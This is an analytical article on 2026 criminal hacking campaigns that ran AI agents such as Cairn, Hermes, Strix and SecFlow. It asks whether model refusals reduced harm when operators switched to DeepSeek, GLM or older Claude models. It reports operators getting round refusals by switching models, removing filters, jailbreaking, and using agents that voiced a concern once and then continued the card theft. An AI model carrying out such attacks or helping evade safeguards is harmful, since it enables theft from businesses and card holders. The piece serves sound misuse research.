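Tracing an operator who mixes Claude, DeepSeek and GLM may require the companies behind them to compare records, and poor relations between those companies probably make that harder. In the same threat report that described the hacking cases, Anthropic accused seven Chinese labs of distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs. CyberScoop names DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu, the company behind Z.ai, among the seven. The accusation is unrelated to the break-ins, but the companies have little reason to trust one another with customer data.

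### What did Cairn's author say?

Reuters sent questions to Cairn's author, le1xia0, for its October story. According to Claims Journal, le1xia0 acknowledged the message but didn't immediately answer. An answer may have come after publication.

In an earlier post on X, le1xia0 wrote that Cairn "was not designed for hacking attacks" and that any harmful use was "not my intention". The first claim fits Fagerland's description of the software. But a general tool can still be very useful to hackers, and by October le1xia0 had good reason to know that Cairn was.

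Cairn's author, le1xia0, could probably do little about either campaign directly. Users run Cairn on their own servers and connect it to models through their own accounts, so le1xia0 has no customers to ban. Le1xia0 can change the official version, but people who already have a copy can keep using it and remove any restrictions they dislike, much as the September operator removed the filters from Hermes.

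Requiring a password on every Cairn panel would be useful for legitimate security testers, some of whom had exposed their clients' weaknesses. But if Cairn had required passwords in October, the whole campaign might have stayed hidden, because Fagerland found the Chinese-speaking hacker only because the panels were open.

### How far did the server takedowns help?

Gambit contacted many of the affected companies and took steps to shut down the attacker's infrastructure. Sela thanks several partners for helping to warn victims, take down servers and do research. They include Daniel Gordon and the Shadowserver Foundation, a nonprofit that alerts network owners to hacked and vulnerable machines. InternetUA reports that Gambit also worked with Cloudflare, which carries and filters traffic for many websites.

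These partners could only help disrupt the machines and web addresses used in the attacks, not cut off the operator's access to AI models. To remove a server, investigators normally have to identify it and persuade its hosting company to suspend the customer. A company such as Cloudflare can also block an address within its own network. Any skimmer that sends card numbers to a blocked address stops delivering them until the attacker supplies a new address.

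However, replacing a server is cheap, and an attacker with a backup can copy the tools across. According to InternetUA, Cloudflare said the attacker was still creating new servers, which suggests that this happened. Because the remark is second-hand, it is uncertain exactly what Cloudflare saw.

NorForge had a similar problem in October. Its first searches found a handful of open Cairn panels, and further scans soon found new ones, many belonging to the same attackers. When Snorre Fagerland published on 19 October, he withheld the addresses until the panels could be taken down, because anyone who visited them could see victims' passwords and weaknesses. So at least some of the panels were probably still online about two and a half weeks after he began finding them.

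The busiest group seemed to prefer one network, run by Cgi Global Limited, which gave investigators an obvious company to contact about many of the panels. That doesn't show the company knew what its customers were doing, and the group could move its panels to another network.

Taking down the attacker's servers doesn't repair the victims' websites. Constantin reports that the attacker had set up an automatic job at one American wine retailer that reinstalled the skimmer every two minutes, even after the company put up a fresh copy of its site. The retailer had to find and remove that job itself. Warning victims may therefore have done more immediate good than removing servers, where the company acted on the warning.

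Neither measure recovers stolen card data. Banks can cancel the cards if they learn which ones are affected, but the attacker may already have sold or used the numbers.

Two months after Gambit's takedown effort, a card thief could still use Strix with models rented through OpenRouter. In the November thefts that SOCRadar uncovered, the operator ran Strix against 26 payment and affiliate companies in nine days, according to ThreatRoundup's *AI Agents Stole 737,793 Cards From Payment Processors for $3 a Target* (2026). SOCRadar has medium confidence that agents from Cairn then extracted the card data. About 400,000 of the stolen cards had not expired. SOCRadar hasn't identified the operator, who may have had no connection with the earlier campaigns.

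## What an attacker's choice of models can and cannot prove

It is tempting to conclude from the September breaches that the newer models' refusals achieved nothing, because the operator moved to other models and stole the cards anyway. The reasoning is:

1. Some models refused the hacker's requests.
2. Other models complied.
3. Those other models were good enough for the attack.
4. Therefore the safeguards on the first models did not prevent the harm.

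The September evidence supports the first three steps well, and the fourth follows if "the harm" means that the operator broke into companies and stole card data. But the refusals may still have made a difference, depending on how many companies the operator would have breached with the newer models' help. Gambit counted at least 27 breached companies in six days. If the newer models' help would have raised the total to 60, for example, the refusals spared up to 33 companies.

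People also conclude that hackers choose the models that complied because those models have weak safeguards. The news site Forkast wrote of July's Unit 42 case that attackers are "choosing their AI infrastructure based on the absence of guardrails". This is hard to infer from the choice alone, because DeepSeek's models are cheap as well as compliant.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 70% of hackers who cared only about price would pick DeepSeek, as would 80% of those who cared only about avoiding refusals. Learning that a hacker picked DeepSeek would then barely change the odds that they cared about refusals rather than price, multiplying them by 80/70, or about 1.14.

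A hacker's choice of model is more informative when the hacker gives something up to make it, as the September operator did by moving to an older Claude model after refusals. There is no evidence that choosing DeepSeek and GLM involved a similar sacrifice, so direct tests are a much better guide to those models' safeguards than the operator's preferences.

### Did the refusals fail, or did they raise the cost?

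A competing interpretation is that refusals work by pushing hackers to worse or more expensive tools. Hackers presumably start with the model they think is the best value, so being forced to switch should usually leave them worse off. The September operator may have lost little, though, because Opus 4.6 was only modestly weaker at hacking than the next version.

Both readings predict that some attackers will switch models and succeed, so another example of that doesn't help to choose between them. Other evidence would:

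| Evidence | If refusals achieved little | If refusals imposed a real cost |
|---|---|---|
| Time from the first refusal to the next working attack | Minutes or hours | Days or weeks |
| Success rate on similar targets after the switch | About the same | Clearly lower |
| Operator's typing and corrections per target | About the same | Clearly higher |
| Hackers who stop after a refusal | Few | Many |

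Gambit may already have some of this evidence for one operator. The Hermes logs could show when the newer models refused, what the operator had asked for and how soon the work resumed with Opus 4.6, but not how many other people gave up. Only the model providers could estimate that, and even they would struggle to distinguish hackers who gave up from those who moved to a competitor.

A provider could learn more by adding a block to an older model on a known date, then working with investigators to compare how attacks changed among hackers who had been using that model and hackers who never had. Without the second group, the comparison could mislead, because harnesses improve and websites fix their weaknesses in the meantime. Nobody appears to have published such a study.

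### How do other attacks in 2026 compare?

In the case behind Forkast's claim, Unit 42 found that the attacker who ran DeepSeek in Hermes had also set up Qwen, GLM, Kimi and MiniMax, all from Chinese companies. None of the DeepSeek agent's unsupervised attempts to break in succeeded, but the attacker manually took data from three organisations and ran commands on 11 other systems.

Forkast wrote that controls on Claude and on OpenAI's platforms had blocked this attacker. That is right about OpenAI, which told Unit 42 that its safeguards had refused requests. The attacker kept trying after the refusals, which helped OpenAI find and disable an account it believed was linked to the campaign before Unit 42 shared its findings.

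There is no comparable evidence about Claude. The attacker's Claude Code history has only ten entries, covering model checks, connection tests and one request to install software. None was a request for an attack, so Claude had nothing to refuse. Unit 42 thinks Western companies' controls probably influenced the attacker's choice. Its threat intelligence director, Andy Piazza, also gave a simpler explanation, that the limited use was consistent with trying out tools to find a preferred set (Poireault, 2026, *Chinese Hacker Uses DeepSeek AI to Orchestrate Vulnerability Exploits*).

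An OpenAI model may also have helped with the attacks that worked. Unit 42 found signs that the attacker had used Codex, OpenAI's programming harness, in the folders where they developed exploits, and it noted a correlation between those folders and the successful campaigns. No chat logs survive to confirm that the model helped. If it did, OpenAI contributed to the successful attacks despite its documented refusals, while DeepSeek ran the ones that failed.

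The failures are also weak evidence that refusals had pushed the attacker to a worse model. Unit 42 attributes them to the targets' settings and thinks the attacks narrowly failed. A stronger model might have failed on the same servers, or it might have found better targets.

The security company Hunt.io reported two further cases. It described the first in *Suspected Chinese Operators Use Claude Code and DeepSeek to Target Government* (2026), published in July. The attackers ran DeepSeek v4 Pro with Claude Code and compromised government systems in Afghanistan and Thailand and two companies in Taiwan. Claude Code is a harness rather than a model, and Hunt.io names DeepSeek as the model behind the reasoning. DeepSeek may therefore have been the only model involved, although Hunt.io calls the arrangement a "two-model split" and Paganini (2026), in *Claude Code and DeepSeek Powered Chinese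 Cyber Espionage Campaign*, also says the attackers divided the work between two AI models. If DeepSeek was the only model, the attack is not evidence about Claude's refusals.

Hunt.io published the second case on 3 September, in *Chinese-Speaking Operator Uses AI Agents to Target Government and Education Systems* (2026). The operator had built SecFlow, a system that could switch between settings for Claude, Qwen and DeepSeek without changing how it assigned tasks. The operator broke into a district government's systems in Beijing, a university's campus card system and an education platform. One of SecFlow's five settings ran a model labelled DeepSeek inside software made for Claude. An agent's name suggests that the October campaign used a similar arrangement.

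SecFlow is the clearest evidence that changing models can take almost no effort. Once an operator has built such a system, the main disadvantage of a refusal is whatever they lose by using a different model. Hunt.io doesn't establish that the operator ever switched because of a refusal, and someone might want the same flexibility to save money or keep working through an outage.

SOCRadar published its report on the November thefts, *AI Agents Breach Payment Processors*, on 30 November. According to ThreatRoundup, the attacker took card data from three payment processors: one in Spain, one in the UK and one that deals with Russia. Five more organisations had confirmed exposure of some kind. Faisal reports that the first 24 scans used DeepSeek v4.1 Flash, the model the September operator used for the break-ins. The last four used a variant that was supposed to refuse fewer requests.

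Faisal reports that SOCRadar said the change might have been an attempt to get past safeguards. But those safeguards don't seem to have been stopping much. The agent raised a concern about the scope of the work once and then carried on, and iTnews' *AI agents helped steal 93,000 Australian card numbers* reports that none of the agents refused a task. The attacker may have changed models as a precaution, or to see whether the other one worked better. So even a deliberate switch to a model with weaker safeguards doesn't prove that the previous model had been refusing.

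Those 24 scans also partly make up for the lack of published safeguard tests on v4.1 Flash. They suggest that it will do this kind of work with little resistance, at least in Strix. They don't show how it would respond to an openly criminal request.

CyberCartel, the group that attacked Latin American banks, used a different mix of models. *CARLIY0S*, published on 21 October by Straiker, a company that sells security for AI agents, describes a system with Claude Sonnet and Opus, Grok and Kimi in different roles. Four roles used Claude to weigh attack options and debate targets, and one of the four made the final decision. On 24 September, Straiker obtained a snapshot of the group's database of stolen credentials, which held 4,493 records, including passwords and financial account details.

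| Finder | Main models | Known refusals | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gambit | Claude Opus 4.6, DeepSeek, GLM | Newer models refused | Operator's staging server |
| NorForge | DeepSeek, probably | None known | Open control panels |
| Unit 42 | DeepSeek | OpenAI refused requests | Attacker's exposed files |
| Hunt.io, July | DeepSeek | None known | Open directory |
| Hunt.io, September | Claude, Qwen and DeepSeek settings | None known | Five open directories |
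| Straiker | Claude, Grok, Kimi | None known | Group's own database, scripts and settings |
| SOCRadar | DeepSeek, then a less restricted variant | None; one concern raised | Exposed server |

DeepSeek appears in six of the seven cases, usually in a harness that could have run another model, but refusals appear in only two. The evidence that hackers repeatedly use DeepSeek for attacks is therefore much stronger than the evidence that refusals drove them to it.

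CyberCartel doesn't fit the pattern, since Straiker's account of the main system doesn't mention DeepSeek. The group gave Claude the final decision, which would be odd if hackers simply picked the models least likely to refuse. Like the September operator, CyberCartel gave Claude the job that seemed to need the most judgement. Claude's capability could explain both choices.

DeepSeek's models don't always comply either. In November, *Jailbroken DeepSeek Agent Evades Antivirus in Telecom Attack* (Laurente-Ticong, 2026) described a reported breach of a European telecoms company in which a jailbroken DeepSeek agent reached a database holding millions of patient records. The attacker would have had little reason to jailbreak a model that never refused.

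### Which attackers do investigators find?

These cases are not a random sample of hackers who use AI. Most came to light because somebody left files or a control panel open on the internet. *INC and The Gentlemen Ransomware Affiliates Expose 8,257 AI Messages* (Ahmed, 2026) describes another such case, in which SOCRadar found seven exposed servers linked to two ransomware gangs. Careful attackers are less likely to appear in this kind of evidence, and they may prefer different models.

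People who gave up after a refusal are even harder to find because they have no victims and probably no server full of stolen data. Suppose 100 criminals ask a well-guarded model for help and it refuses them all. Investigators later find the servers of one in ten of those who switch to another model.

| Invented example | Most carry on | Most give up |
|---|---|---|
| Criminals who give up | 10 | 90 |
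| Criminals who carry on | 90 | 10 |
| Cases that investigators find | 9 | 1 |
| Found cases in which refusals stopped the criminal | 0 | 0 |

Whether a model's refusals stop 10% of criminals or 90%, every case investigators find involves someone who carried on anyway, so the refusals look useless. The higher rate would leave fewer cases, but the number of cases would only show how well refusals work if we also knew how many criminals had tried.

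The way investigators search also affects what they find. NorForge looked for the control panels of particular harnesses, so it found people who used those harnesses. In the Unit 42 case, the Hermes agent exposed the attacker's files by starting a file server in the wrong folder. Hackers who leave agents unsupervised may therefore be easier to catch than those who work by hand. If they also prefer cheap models for long unattended jobs, the published cases will make DeepSeek seem more widely used than it is.

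Model providers can see misuse even when a hacker hasn't left a server open, but each sees mainly its own customers. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025) described attackers who had built their system around Claude Code. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI*, published a month earlier, covered people who misused ChatGPT. A count of the models attackers use would be very lopsided if it relied on only one company's reports.

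OpenAI found some evidence of hackers using several companies' models. It banned a group of Chinese-language accounts that had used ChatGPT to help with phishing and malware, and to look into further automation through DeepSeek. These users seem to have been interested in DeepSeek while still using ChatGPT. Some hackers who use a second model also keep using the first.

Most of the investigators also sell security products. Unit 42 follows its findings with a list of Palo Alto products, and Hunt.io invites readers to book a demonstration. Straiker says that, to its knowledge, its investigation is the first of its kind to document a criminal group's AI operations from the group's own working environment. Gambit had published an account based on a criminal's own server a month earlier, so Straiker's claim is true only if "group" or "first of its kind" is defined fairly narrowly.

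These companies have a commercial reason to publish dramatic cases and not dull ones, though that doesn't make their findings false. Their less flattering findings about AI attackers are especially credible, because a company that wanted only to frighten customers would have left them out. Unit 42 reported that the autonomous attacks had all failed. Hunt.io found that SecFlow had accepted an unsupported claim of success and passed it on to later tasks. More than 27 follow-up tests failed, but the system kept giving its agents work based on the original claim.

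### What does it cost an attacker to switch?

This example is an illustration, not an estimate of what happened in either campaign. It starts from the rough October averages of $4 per attempted site and an 8% success rate. The other figures are invented. The average cost of a breach is:

cost per breach = cost per attempt ÷ success rate

If each attempt costs $4 and 8% of attempts succeed, a breach costs $50 on average. If the attacker's preferred model refuses, and the fallback costs the same to run but succeeds half as often, the average rises to $100.

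| Model | Cost per attempt | Success rate | Cost per breach | Breaches from a $5,000 budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First choice | $4 | 8% | $50 | 100 |
| Fallback, half as successful | $4 | 4% | $100 | 50 |
| Fallback, half as successful at half the price | $2 | 4% | $50 | 100 |
| Fallback, one-eighth as successful | $4 | 1% | $400 | About 12 |

Doubling the cost of a breach from $50 to $100 makes the attack unprofitable only for criminals who expect to earn between those two amounts. A criminal who can sell access to a small website for $70 makes a $20 profit with the first model but loses $30 with the fallback, so they should stop. One who expects to earn $1,000 from each breach still makes a $900 profit with the fallback.

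Card theft can be worth far more than that. The September operator stole an average of about 22,000 records per compromised company, although all the confirmed card records came from two of them. Even at one cent each, the records would be worth an average of more than $220 per company, so a breach that cost $100 would be profitable before other expenses.

However, refusals can reduce harm without deterring anyone. An attacker with a fixed budget of $5,000 might be able to breach 100 companies with a stronger model, but only 50 with a weaker one. If refusals made the attacker switch to the weaker model, they would spare 50 companies, but this would be almost invisible from outside. An investigator would find a criminal who had switched models and breached 50 companies, and might well conclude that the refusals had failed.

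A richer attacker could get back to 100 breaches by spending $10,000 and making about 2,500 attempts instead of 1,250. This works only if there are enough suitable targets. An attacker interested in a few dozen payment processors might run out, though one willing to break into any online shop is unlikely to.

A weaker fallback doesn't always cost more per breach, as the third row of the table shows. If it succeeds half as often but each attempt costs half as much, the cost per breach stays at $50. The price differences between real models can be much larger. UK AISI estimates that a long simulated attack costs about 71 times as much with Opus 4.6 as with DeepSeek v4 Pro. At those prices, DeepSeek could succeed about one seventy-first as often and cost no more per success.

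That arithmetic doesn't apply if the fallback model's success rate is zero, because then no number of attempts will produce a breach and the refusals do prevent the attack. A zero success rate is unlikely for break-ins at poorly defended shops, which several models can manage.

The sum also leaves out the operator's time. If each attempt takes five minutes of the operator's attention, valued at $12 an hour, that adds $1 per attempt, and a breach with the first model costs $62.50. If the fallback needs more help and takes 20 minutes, that adds $4 per attempt, and a breach costs $200. The model fees per attempt haven't changed, but the total cost per breach has more than tripled. For a model that steers the work, as Claude did in Hermes, this extra attention could matter more than the price of tokens.

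Skill has a less predictable effect. An experienced hacker can correct a weak model's mistakes or do the work by hand, as the attacker in the Unit 42 case did. A beginner may not be able to do either, so a refusal that only inconveniences an expert could end a beginner's attack. The success rate in the formula therefore depends on both the person and the model, and we can't get it by testing the model alone.

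More attempts may also raise an attacker's risk of being traced, because each one gives a target or a provider another chance to notice. If every attempt had an independent 0.01% chance of leading to the attacker, the total risk would be about 12% after 1,250 attempts and about 22% after 2,500. Nobody knows the real figure, and it must vary enormously between attackers. A criminal who never expects to be arrested will ignore the extra risk, but for others it could be a stronger reason to stop than another $50 per breach.
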